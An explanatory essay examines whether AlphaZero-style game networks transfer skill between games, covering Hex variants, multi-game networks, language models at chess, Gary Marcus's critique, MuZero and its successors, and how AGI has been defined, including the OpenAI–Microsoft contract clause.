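Transfer is harder when the rules change than when only the board size does. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. In misère Hex, the player who connects them loses. Every standard Hex network scored 0% at misère Hex without further training, since each was trying to make the connection that loses. But after 20 hours of fine-tuning, the network from the standard 11×11 game won 98% of its games against a network that had learned misère Hex from scratch. Presumably its knowledge of which stones can be connected still applied, and only the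 goal had to be reversed. The network from the 19×19 board won only 3% after the same fine-tuning. A network that scores 0% without further training can therefore end up much stronger or much weaker after fine-tuning than one trained from scratch.

### From one game to a different one

Soemers and colleagues next moved networks between different games in the same family. One family had six games in which a player wins by making a line of pieces, such as Gomoku (five in a row) and Connect6 (six in a row, with two stones per turn). Another had four kinds of shogi.

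Zero-shot transfer mostly failed. Of the 30 possible transfers from one line game to another, only three gave a win rate above 5%, all to Connect6. The best, from Gomoku, reached 37%.

The main exception is Minishogi, a 5×5 version of shogi. The Minishogi network won 97% of its games at full shogi against a network that had trained on full shogi. That opponent must have been playing badly, which makes the result less impressive, though it looks like the best transfer result in the paper. The network for Hasami Shogi also won 53% of its games at full shogi, and hardly anything in Hasami Shogi could have prepared it for that, since each player has only one type of piece and captured pieces never return. The full shogi network had 3.2 million weights, the most of any in the experiments, but only 160 GPU-hours of training. AlphaZero used 60,000 processor-hours on shogi, though on different chips.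 As with the Hex results, the Minishogi network probably did well because it got more useful practice in the same time and faced a poor opponent.

Fine-tuning helped in the line games. Networks first trained on Gomoku, Pentalath or Squava, then fine-tuned on Connect6 for 20 hours, won 92% to 95% of their games against a Connect6 network trained from scratch. No transfer between line games seriously hurt performance.

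These win rates may overstate the benefit of transfer. The transferred networks had trained for 40 hours in total and their opponents for only 20, so a win rate slightly above 50% may not mean that transfer saved any training time. The two sides also often had networks of different sizes, because the number of weights depended on the game a network first learned. When Soemers and colleagues repeated the tests with matching layer sizes, the Gomoku network still won 93% at Connect6, but the Squava network fell from 94% to 41%, and the Minishogi network, which had won 87% at shogi after fine-tuning, fell to 65%. Size clearly accounted for some of the apparent gain. Results may also vary a lot from one training run to the next.

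The clearest negative transfer came from Diagonal Hex, a variant in which only cells that touch "diagonally", across a single edge between them, count as connected. After 20 hours on 13×13 Diagonal Hex and 20 more on 13×13 Hex, a network lost every game to one that had spent 20 hours on Hex alone. Making the layers the same size did not change this result. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the rules for what counts as connected may be too different. They also suggest that the network's estimates of who is winning start out badly wrong, because ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex. But the network from the small 7×7 Diagonal Hex board won 99% of its games on 13×13 Hex.

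More training may not correct a bad start, because in self-play the network learns from its own games. Soemers and colleagues tested one remedy on variants of a single game. They reset the last layers to random values before fine-tuning, so that the network would begin with less biased play. This made little difference overall.

Hand-written chess knowledge behaves in a similar way. *Evolutionary Transfer Learning for Dragonchess* (O'Connor, Hoag and colleagues, 2026) took the rules that Stockfish has used to score chess positions and applied them to Dragonchess, a game played on three stacked boards. For example, a dragon got the value of a queen and a unicorn the value of a knight. The program played poorly with the copied rules. It became much stronger after an evolutionary algorithm adjusted 25 scaling factors in the rules by repeatedly varying them and keeping the variations that performed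 best. This shows that the copied rules were a usable starting point, but they would count as positive transfer only if tuning them also gave better results than tuning from arbitrary values.

### Go to chess

Nobody seems to have published a test of a Go network on chess, with or without fine-tuning. DeepMind did not report one, and Soemers and colleagues did not include Go or chess in their transfer experiments. Plaat says that a network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well, but he reports no experiment. He is almost certainly right, because the network's arrays for one game do not fit the other.

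The method of Soemers and colleagues would at least make the test possible. Go has one type of piece, so the program would copy what the network had learned about stones to all six types of chess piece. The network would therefore treat a king and a pawn the same way at first. It would also give the same probability to every move that ends on a given square, whichever piece makes it, and its first moves would be close to random.

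The effect of fine-tuning is less clear. The closest case in the experiments is the transfer from line games in which players only place stones to Dai Hasami Shogi, a line game in which pieces move and capture. All five networks scored 0% before fine-tuning. Afterward, they won between 50% and 54% of their games against a network trained from scratch, so the transfer had roughly no effect. Go and chess differ more than those games do, since they don't share a goal. The most likely result is a small benefit or a small harm, though the Hex results are a reason not to be confident in this. Even a clear benefit would appear only after the network had trained on chess, so it would not make the popular story true.

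### One network for several games

Transfer happens between tasks learned one after another. A single network can instead train on several tasks at once, which Plaat and others call multi-task learning. Fujita did this with AlphaZero's method on three simple games: Connect 4, Gomoku on a 9×9 board, and Othello.

Fujita's program, AlphaViT, replaces AlphaZero's network with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The transformer processes the board as a list of small overlapping patches, one for each point, and the list can be any length. An extra item in the list identifies the game being played. The rest of the program, including the search and the self-play training, follows AlphaZero.

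The ratings below are Elo ratings from tournaments between these programs and a few simpler ones, so they are comparable only within a column. The AlphaZero here is Fujita's own version, which was trained on home computers with consumer graphics cards and is much weaker than DeepMind's.

| | Connect 4 | Gomoku | Othello | Othello on a 6×6 board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, a network for each game and board | 2,114 | 2,038 | 1,996 | 2,034 |
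| AlphaViT, a network for each game | 1,846 | 1,966 | 2,017 | 1,819 |
| AlphaViT, one network for all three games | 1,950 | 2,024 | 1,910 | 1,090 |
| Tree search with no network, 400 simulations | 1,516 | 1,161 | 1,373 | 1,579 |

On the boards it had trained on, the network that learned all three games stayed within 165 rating points of AlphaZero. A 165-point gap means AlphaZero would win about seven games in ten. The shared network beat the AlphaViT networks that specialised in Connect 4 and in Gomoku. Fujita suggests that learning several games may protect a network against overfitting, or learning accidental features of its training games. Unlike the shared network, the specialised Gomoku networks got worse after a certain point in training.

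The results in the last column, for 6×6 Othello, are less encouraging. Neither AlphaViT network had trained on that board. The network trained only on Othello still played well on it, but the one trained on three games was weaker than a plain tree search with no learning. So a network that plays several games with the same weights can still play poorly on a slightly smaller board.

The best-known attempt to put many tasks into one network is DeepMind's Gato, which Scott Reed and colleagues described in 2022 in *A Generalist Agent*. Gato was a transformer with about 1.2 billion weights. Using the same weights for every task, it played Atari video games, captioned images, held conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. Its designers converted words, image patches and joint movements into one sequence of numbers, so every task had the same input and output format. Unlike AlphaZero,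 Gato learned mostly by imitating recordings, many of them made by specialised programs that had already mastered the tasks. It reached at least half the expert's score on about 450 of 604 tasks, but Go and chess were not among them. Gato was early evidence that one network could learn many unrelated skills, though usually not as well as the experts it imitated.

### Language models at the board

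General language models now handle a wider range of tasks than Gato. They also avoid the problem of arrays that don't fit, because a program can describe a chess or Go position in text and the model can reply with a move in text. But their chess playing is weak evidence of transfer. The text they learn from includes many recorded chess games and much writing about chess, so chess is not a new task for them.

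Developers can train a language model to play board games well. In 2024 John Schultz and other researchers at DeepMind described a model trained on chess, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, Connect Four and Hex. With a search in which the model itself worked out the consequences of each move, it reached grandmaster strength at chess. But it was built for board games, so it had the breadth of Fujita's network, not of a chatbot.

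Ordinary general models did much worse when they had to play unaided. *ChessArena* (2025) ranked some of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, alongside Maia-1100, a small chess network that imitates amateur players rated around 1100. Maia-1100 came first and lost no games. The language models lost many games without being checkmated. In one setting GPT-4.1 lost 38 games, 34 of them by forfeit, which in tests like this usually means a model kept proposing illegal moves.

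Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, started its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament between language models, which o3 won. *Game Arena* (2026) reports on ten models from five leading companies as of February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest chess rating, 1,325, just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 1,297. These ratings compare the models only with each other and don't correspond to human ratings. The paper also used Stockfish to estimate each side's chances throughout the games. The models were about equal in the opening, and then the weaker ones steadily lost ground, as one would expect of models that were trained on a lot of opening theory and then have to work out moves for themselves. In the standard test every model favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers added a version with set openings.

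Companies have released much stronger models since early 2026, so results from then probably understate what general models can do now. But the gap between those results and the play of chess engines is very large. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) names Stockfish 18 as the strongest chess engine, and engines are far better than any human player, let alone an 1100-rated amateur.

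Press and Golubev tested whether models can find ideas that hold beyond a single position, rather than how well they play. For each of 100 positions from master games, a model saw four later positions that followed the best move and four that followed a weaker one. It had to write a short piece of code that returned true for the first group and false for the second. The researchers then tried the code on 24 new positions, including eight near misses in which the player had made the right move but later lost the advantage. The score was the code's lowest accuracy across the three kinds of new position.

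Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest of the eight models, at 17.3%. The models tended to pick out details, such as the exact squares of the two queens, that fitted the examples but didn't apply to other positions. When Press and Golubev instead had each model propose general ideas and check them against 200,000 positions first, Fable 5 rose to 29.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol to 20.5%. The same procedure produced useful ideas in Go, draughts and shogi without any adjustment. So the models had more usable chess knowledge than their first answers suggested, but needed a way to test it.

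Chess is too familiar to be a good test of how models handle new games. *GENSTRAT* (2026) instead has twelve general models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, play 50 games against each other for chips, with each game chosen to be as different as possible from those already picked. In each game, paired models play twice and swap seats. They have no memory of earlier deals, so the tournament measures how well a finished model copes with many games, not how quickly it could learn one.

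A general model with access to a computer does not have to play chess well, because it can run the chess engine Stockfish. Its results would then show how well the whole system plays, but little about what the model had learned.

### What chess players carry over

People never start from scratch, as a program with random weights does. Plaat notes that they usually pick up a new task from a few examples because they already know related ones. A Go player learning chess can read the rules, knows what a sacrifice is and is used to thinking several moves ahead. It is less certain how much of the player's skill at Go carries over.

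An experiment with chess players suggests that much of a player's skill is specific to the game. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon, who had helped build the General Problem Solver, showed players chess positions for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. A master did far better than weaker players when the positions came from real games, but the advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. The master had learned patterns that occur in chess rather than acquiring a better memory.

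Schools have often taught chess in the hope that it will improve children's thinking in general. In 2016 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of 24 studies of chess lessons and found a modest average benefit, larger for mathematics than for reading. But almost none of the studies compared chess with another enjoyable activity, so the benefit could have come from the novelty or the extra attention. A randomised trial in England, published the same year, gave pupils in about half of 100 primary schools 30 hours of chess lessons. A year after the lessons ended, those pupils were no better at mathematics than pupils in the other schools.

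## What the Go and chess result shows about generality

Silver and colleagues do not call the program a general AI in either AlphaZero paper. They end the *Science* version by saying that their results bring the field "a step closer" to an old ambition, a game-playing system that can learn to master any game. The preprint had no such sentence. Its abstract claimed superhuman performance in "many challenging domains", which they changed to "many challenging games" in *Science*.

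People who cite AlphaZero as an early general AI need a longer argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. One training method mastered Go, chess and shogi with almost no adjustment.
2. The three games differ in ways that matter.
3. A method that masters different tasks without redesign is general.
4. So AlphaZero is a step towards general AI.

This account is better than the popular story because it doesn't require one network to have learned both games. The fullest criticism of it came from Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he called DeepMind's results "undeniably impressive" but thought the company drew the wrong lesson from them.

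### How much people built in

DeepMind changed only the input and output formats, the exploration noise and the learning-rate schedule between games. Silver and colleagues report that independent training runs reached similar strength, so the result didn't depend on one lucky run.

Earlier programs that learned chess, several of which Silver and colleagues describe in the preprint, needed much more human help than AlphaZero. NeuroChess used 175 features designed by people and won 13% of its games against the program GnuChess. Giraffe's input included maps of the least valuable piece attacking and defending each square, and it played about as well as an international master. These programs learned to judge positions, but they chose moves using alpha-beta search with a variety of hand-written extensions.

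Still, a method can stay the same from game to game and have a lot built into it. Marcus was mainly objecting to the AlphaGo Zero paper, which described the program as starting "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate. He writes the abilities of any person or machine as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in formats for representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be tiny, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Marcus argues that DeepMind's programs were nothing like this:

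- Programmers wrote the tree search. The network didn't discover it by playing.
- The sliding pattern detectors (convolution) assume that a pattern means roughly the same thing wherever it appears on the board. Marcus would be "astonished" if the program could do as well, with similar training, without them or something equivalent.
- Programmers also supplied the rules and the format of the board.
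- AlphaGo Zero used the symmetry of the Go board, and DeepMind left this out for chess, where it would have done harm. Marcus takes this as a choice that people made from their knowledge of the games.

The last objection applies to AlphaGo Zero but not to AlphaZero, which ignored symmetry in Go as well as in chess. The other objections are correct, and DeepMind discloses the facts behind them. The preprint lists the knowledge built into AlphaZero, including a network structure that matches the board's grid and the use of the rules to simulate moves, determine when a game ends and score it.

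To show that the built-in parts mattered, Marcus compares these programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari video games. That system received only the screen's pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, with no rules and no tree search, so it was much closer to a blank slate. Marcus assumes that it could not have learned to play Go well. He also suspects, without evidence, that DeepMind tried this, failed and didn't report it. But his broader inference, that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra structure, is hard to dispute, because its rating fell by more than 2,000 points without search.

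Marcus does not fault the program itself. He had long argued that AI should combine neural networks with older techniques such as tree search, and he calls DeepMind's system "a deeply structured hybrid" close to what he had been recommending. He objects that DeepMind presented a good example of the value of built-in structure as an argument against it. He admits that his own case for built-in knowledge is weaker than his criticism, because nobody had systematically searched for the kinds that help across many problems.

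A program's generality depends less on how much structure is built into it than on how many problems that structure suits. Tree search and sliding pattern detectors can be built in once and used for many games, unlike rules about king safety. But any method is still limited to problems that fit its built-in assumptions.

### Three games of one kind

The games differ in ways that matter. In shogi, unlike in Go or chess, a captured piece changes sides, and its new owner may later drop it back onto the board. According to the preprint, shogi is significantly harder than chess in computational terms, and programs had only recently beaten human champions at it. AlphaZero needed extra input grids to count the captured pieces each player held, and seven extra output grids for the drops.

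The network suits chess less well than Go, which also helps DeepMind's case. Marcus can explain some of the success in Go by how well the sliding detectors suit the board, but that explanation is weaker for chess.

However, the games also have a great deal in common, and the method depends on it. Marcus describes them as two-player, zero-sum, deterministic, discrete games of perfect information. AlphaZero uses each of these properties:

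| Property | How AlphaZero uses it | An example without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information: both players see everything | The search starts from the exact current position | Poker, where the opponent's cards are hidden |
| Two players, zero-sum: one side's gain is the other's loss | The search flips the sign of a position's value for the opponent's moves | Diplomacy, where several players form alliances |
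| Deterministic: no chance | Each move leads to exactly one next position | Backgammon, with its dice |
| Discrete: separate turns and a fixed list of moves | The network gives every possible move a probability | Steering a car |

In poker, for example, the program can't see the opponent's cards, so the search has no single position to start from. It could guess the cards and search from there, but a good player also has to think about what the opponent believes and sometimes bluff.

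Marcus concludes that AlphaZero's machinery may well be enough for other games in this class, "with diminishing effectiveness the further one moves from its core cases". He mentions *Civilization*, a computer game in which players plan transport networks and weigh armies against farming under uncertainty, and charades, which requires acting and some idea of what other people are thinking. A program called DeepStack had recently done well at poker, but with different, though related, built-in structures.

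This is a fair account of what the evidence showed in 2018. It's weaker as a prediction, because three successes within one class of games are little evidence of whether the method could work outside it. Marcus himself noted that nobody had yet published a test.

### A general method and a narrow program

The claim that a method is general if it masters different tasks without redesign is close to a definition, and there isn't much to object to as long as "general" describes the method. But most people who talk about general AI mean a trained model that can do many things, or a learner that can pick up unfamiliar tasks. The rest of Marcus's objections are about the trained program:

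- It could not learn the rules of a new game. A person can, often quickly, but AlphaZero relied on programmers to write them in.
- It could not play on a board of another size or shape, or play to lose instead of to win, without retraining from scratch.
- It could not answer simple questions about its own game, such as whether there are more black stones than white ones on the board.
- Nothing showed that it could transfer what it had learned from one game to another.

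Later work answered the objection about board size with fully convolutional networks, which can play on boards of different sizes. *Polygames* (Cazenave, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program using such networks that beat strong human players at Hex on a 19×19 board, which people had often called too hard for learning from self-play alone.

Marcus was partly right about playing to lose. The misère Hex results of Soemers and colleagues suggest that a program needs retraining to do this but does not have to learn from scratch.

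A trained network can be narrow even within a single game. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022), researchers trained AlphaZero on a variant of tic-tac-toe that begins with a brick on the board. When the brick had always started on the same square in training, the program won all 100 games against a strong conventional opponent in that variant and lost all 100 in another. After training with the brick on either of two squares, it won every game in both. In a separate test of 490 games, its win rate was 28% after training on one starting square, 62% after two and 90% after three. The method stayed the same, so AlphaZero's narrowness depends partly on how varied its training is.

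Marcus's objection about transfer was correct for AlphaZero, since DeepMind reported no test of it.

His point about learning new rules is the hardest to answer. Even with Ludii, which turns a game's written rules into input and output grids, the network learns nothing from the rules themselves. It has to play a very large number of games to learn, whereas a person who has read the rules can start playing right away, though badly.

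### Searching without the rules: MuZero

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, addressed the objection that people had built the rules into AlphaZero. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which keeps AlphaZero's tree search but replaces the rules used in that search with a model it learns.

AlphaZero's search used the rules in three ways: to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise when a game had ended. MuZero replaces all of these with learned functions:

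s⁰ = h(observations)
rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns what the program sees, such as a board, into an array of numbers, s⁰. To consider a move a¹, the program feeds s⁰ and the move into g, which returns a new array s¹ and a predicted reward r¹ (points in a video game, for example). Then f, like AlphaZero's network, gives move probabilities and a value for s¹. The search continues from s¹ without building another board. The numbers in s¹ don't have to describe a real position, as long as they lead to good predictions.

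To train these functions, the algorithm takes a position from an earlier game and feeds in the five moves that followed. At each step it compares the predicted rewards with the actual rewards, the predicted values with the later results, and the predicted move probabilities with those from the search. Then it adjusts the weights of all three functions together.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. DeepMind also trained it on 57 Atari games. On a scale where a human tester's score counts as 100%, its median score was 2,041%, against 1,921% for the previous best system. It beat that system in 42 of the 57 games.

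This result largely answers the objection about rules, and it widens the class of problems, since the Atari games have one player and give points during play. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, MuZero learned faster when it used more search in training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced its training objective with one that didn't use search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. These findings are evidence against Marcus's guess that tree search had little value in Atari games because short-term tactics were mostly enough.

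People still supplied much of what MuZero needed. It received the list of legal moves for the current position, though not for the positions it imagined. For chess, DeepMind gave it the last 100 positions instead of eight so that it could predict draws correctly. For Atari, it used a different input format, fewer simulations and a different way of measuring errors in value. Marcus had predicted that a system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than either AlphaZero or DeepMind's earlier Atari system. MuZero has less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero but more built-in algorithms than the Atari system, so he was about half right. DeepMind also trained MuZero separately for each game, so its results give no evidence about transfer from one game to another.

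The first MuZero was designed for environments without chance, and Schrittwieser and colleagues say that it does not directly address games like poker. Other researchers have since relaxed most of these limits. According to *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023), Stochastic MuZero handles chance, and Sampled MuZero handles very large or complicated sets of actions by considering only a sample of them. MuZero has also been put to practical use in compressing video.

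Games with hidden information required a different kind of change. *MAPLE* (2026) describes an earlier program that adapted AlphaZero by guessing the hidden information several times, searching from each guess and averaging the resulting move probabilities. The weakness is that each search proceeds as if nothing were hidden. So the method could be extended beyond Marcus's class of games, but people had to add something to it each time.

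### Matrices, sorting code and proofs

Three other DeepMind systems took AlphaZero's approach out of ordinary games altogether, by turning a problem into a game for one player.

AlphaTensor looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices the school way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) presents the problem as a game played on a three-dimensional block of numbers. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the block and corresponds to one multiplication, and the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found a 47-move solution for 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the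 only numbers are 0 and 1. This was the first improvement on Strassen's method for that case in about 50 years.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system that writes short programs for sorting numbers. Each move adds one low-level processor instruction, and the score depends on whether the resulting program sorts correctly and how fast it is. AlphaDev sorted three numbers in 17 instructions, against 18 for the best human-designed version, and five numbers in 42 instead of 46, but it matched the human record of 28 for four numbers. The new routines are part of a standard C++ library that several million people use.

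AlphaProof proves mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It searches over the steps of a proof instead of the moves of a game. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, though each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days.

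These results are a good answer to the objection that the approach only works for two-player board games. But they don't support the claim that it works without redesign, because DeepMind had to change a lot:

| System | What counts as a move | What people added | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | a move on the board | rules, input and output formats | random weights |
| AlphaTensor | one multiplication | a new network, 5 million solved examples made from random numbers, the symmetries of the problem | random weights |
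| AlphaDev | one processor instruction | a new network that tracks the program and the computer's memory, a separate prediction of speed | random weights |
| AlphaProof | one step in a proof | 80 million formal problems, a search that handles proofs with several parts | a network trained on code and mathematical text, then on human proofs |

Google DeepMind (2022) says that AlphaTensor's problem "significantly departs from traditional games" and that the new network includes "problem-specific inductive biases", meaning assumptions suited to this one problem. Marcus was talking about this sort of built-in structure. The number of possible moves alone forced a change, since a typical case has more than a trillion at each step, while Go and chess have at most a few hundred.

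AlphaProof is the furthest from a blank slate. Its network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of code and mathematics, then trained on roughly 300,000 steps from proofs written by people. This was necessary partly because mathematics has no starting position from which self-play can reach everything else, so the program has to be given problems. A language model provided them by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.

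None of the three systems started from the weights of another, or from AlphaZero's. But AlphaTensor and AlphaProof do show transfer within their own fields. DeepMind trained a single AlphaTensor network on many matrix sizes at once and got better results than by training on each size separately. AlphaProof uses one network for algebra, number theory and other subjects, and it improved steadily on problems it had not trained on. But for the hardest problems it had to generate many variations and train on those, and it solved neither of the combinatorics problems at the Olympiad.

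In all three problems, as in chess, a computer can check the result reliably and with little computation. It can test whether a matrix method gives the right product, run a sorting program on sample inputs, and let Lean verify a proof. Hubert and colleagues credit the success of the whole AlphaZero family to large-scale practice in settings like this. The need for a checkable result probably describes the method's range better than Marcus's list of game properties, since several of those properties have already turned out to be unnecessary. Much of what people do still falls outside that range, such as raising a child or judging whether a theorem is interesting.

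### From the method to general AI

The premises do not establish that AlphaZero was a step towards general AI. They show that a training method works on several tasks, but a general AI would need a model or learner that can do several tasks.

A company could run a general method on one task after another and keep all the trained networks, but the collection would be a "big switch" that still couldn't do a task it had no network for. The method also needs a fast way to score millions of attempts, which most tasks don't have.

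The claim is more convincing if it means that AlphaZero contributed a method, learning guided by search, that a more general system can use, though it wasn't one itself. AlphaProof used this method to improve a network that already had broad knowledge from text.

The Go and chess result supports these claims:

- One training method can reach superhuman strength at several quite different board games.
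- It can do this without records of human games or human advice about good play, if it has the rules and enough computing power.
- A network design that suits Go can also work for chess, where the fit is worse.
- Tree search with a neural network can compete with the alpha-beta search that had dominated computer chess for decades.

It does not support these:

- The program that mastered Go went on to learn chess.
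- Knowing Go helped with chess.
- AlphaZero started with nothing built in.
- The same method would work on any task, or on any game.
- AlphaZero could play an unfamiliar game after reading the rules.
- AlphaZero learned efficiently. It played 44 million games of chess, and, as Chollet argues, enough practice can buy skill without much ability to learn.

### An experiment that would have shown transfer

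To test whether learning Go helps with chess, DeepMind lacked only a way to fit the Go network to a chess position, such as the weight-copying method that Soemers and colleagues later used.

The experiment would start with a Go network trained to full strength. A copy of it would train on chess, keeping the Go weights wherever the two games' formats can be matched. A second network of the same design and size would train on chess from random weights. Both would need the same settings, number of training steps and chips. Each version should run several times because training runs can vary.

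A third version would help explain a positive result. It would start with the Go network's weights shuffled at random within each layer, which keeps their typical sizes but destroys what the network had learned. If the shuffled version learned chess as fast as the intact copy, the advantage would have come from a convenient range of starting values, not from knowledge of Go.

The main measurement would be the number of training steps each network needs to overtake Stockfish. AlphaZero took about 300,000 steps from scratch. If the Go-trained networks consistently overtook it in, say, 200,000 steps and the shuffled ones did not, that would be clear evidence of positive transfer. The researchers should also compare the networks' final strengths, in case an early lead disappears.

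To match the popular story, the network would also have to be able to play Go after learning chess. Networks often lose an old skill when they train on a new one, and a network that lost its skill at Go would play only one game. Mixing some Go into the chess training might prevent this, but then the control networks would have to be designed just as carefully.

Even if the test had succeeded, DeepMind would have used more computing power training a network on Go first than it saved on chess. Go took about 35 times as many processor-hours as chess, so a network that then learned chess instantly would have saved only 3% of the processor-hours spent on Go. Starting with chess makes more sense, because it would save computing power overall if it cut the processor-hours needed for Go by more than 3%.

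## AGI defined by what a system can do

Under most published definitions of AGI, a system qualifies if it reaches a set standard of performance across a range of tasks, whether it learned them through transfer, self-play or separate training on each one. AlphaZero would not qualify under any of these definitions, because each of its trained networks played only one game.

The term AGI used to cover a wider range of tasks. In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Robots then improved much more slowly than software. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that most of the field narrowed the term, first to whatever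 a person can do at a computer and more recently to most of the "economically valuable" tasks among those.

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare how AI companies define AGI. Google defines it as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has written that people often use the term to mean an AI that can match human performance at all tasks, which is much more demanding. Neither definition specifies which humans to compare with. A program that translates Finnish into Korean badly is better at it than the average person, who can't do it at all, but worse than any professional.

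### Most economically valuable work

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", but people usually quote the Charter's wording. "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person to guide every step. "Outperform" means that equalling people is not enough.

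"Most" is harder to pin down, because work can be added up in several ways. Suppose a small economy has ten programmers who earn $150,000 each and twenty care workers who earn $30,000 each. An AI that did all the programming and none of the care would be doing a third of the jobs but 71% of the work by pay. Fletcher and Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" from Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, which an AI agent passes for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, though he calls the result "transformative AI" instead of AGI.

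The Charter also doesn't say whether manual work counts. Fortune (2025) paraphrases the definition as covering "cognitive tasks", but the Charter's definition doesn't include the word "cognitive". If building, cleaning and nursing count, a system without a body might never meet the definition, however well it does computer work.

The Charter's definition leaves out unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children, and doesn't consider whether a system could learn a job that doesn't exist yet. It also makes AGI depend on the economy of the time. Two centuries ago, most people in most countries worked on the land. A fleet of today's self-driving tractors and harvesters would have outperformed them at most of the valuable work without being able to hold a conversation, so it might well have counted as AGI. The threshold can also rise, because work that machines take over usually becomes cheap,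 and the remaining work then makes up a larger share of the economy's value.

### AGI as a clause in a contract

Vague wording does little harm in a mission statement, but OpenAI also used the term AGI in a contract with Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from the start of the partnership in 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so a great deal of money depended on knowing when that had happened.

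In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so the threshold could have been many years away.

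Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it doesn't show how capable a system is. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues point out in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions. Conversely, a company with a very capable system might earn little from it if competitors had equally good ones. Fletcher and Khan add that it isn't clear what it would mean for an AI to "generate" a profit, and that a profit threshold can give both companies a reason to postpone the question or keep it vague.

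Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and according to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. New terms that OpenAI (2025) announced that month required a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until then. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI.

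The arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison reads it as the end of the clause, and The Decoder reports the same. In July, Malik (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised the deal "again", but the main change Malik describes, the loss of exclusivity, was already in the April terms. As of late 2026, nothing in the published terms seems to depend on AGI.

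OpenAI also moved away from the term elsewhere. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April focus less on a future AGI and more on the present than the Charter did.

### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems instead of looking for the moment when AGI arrives. *Levels of AGI* places systems on a grid by performance, meaning how well they do compared with people, and by generality. A narrow system has a clearly limited task or set of tasks, while a general one can do a "wide range of nonphysical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills".

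| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | no AI involved | calculator software | online marketplaces where people do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least as good as the middle of the range of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
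| 4: Virtuoso | at least as good as the top 1% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

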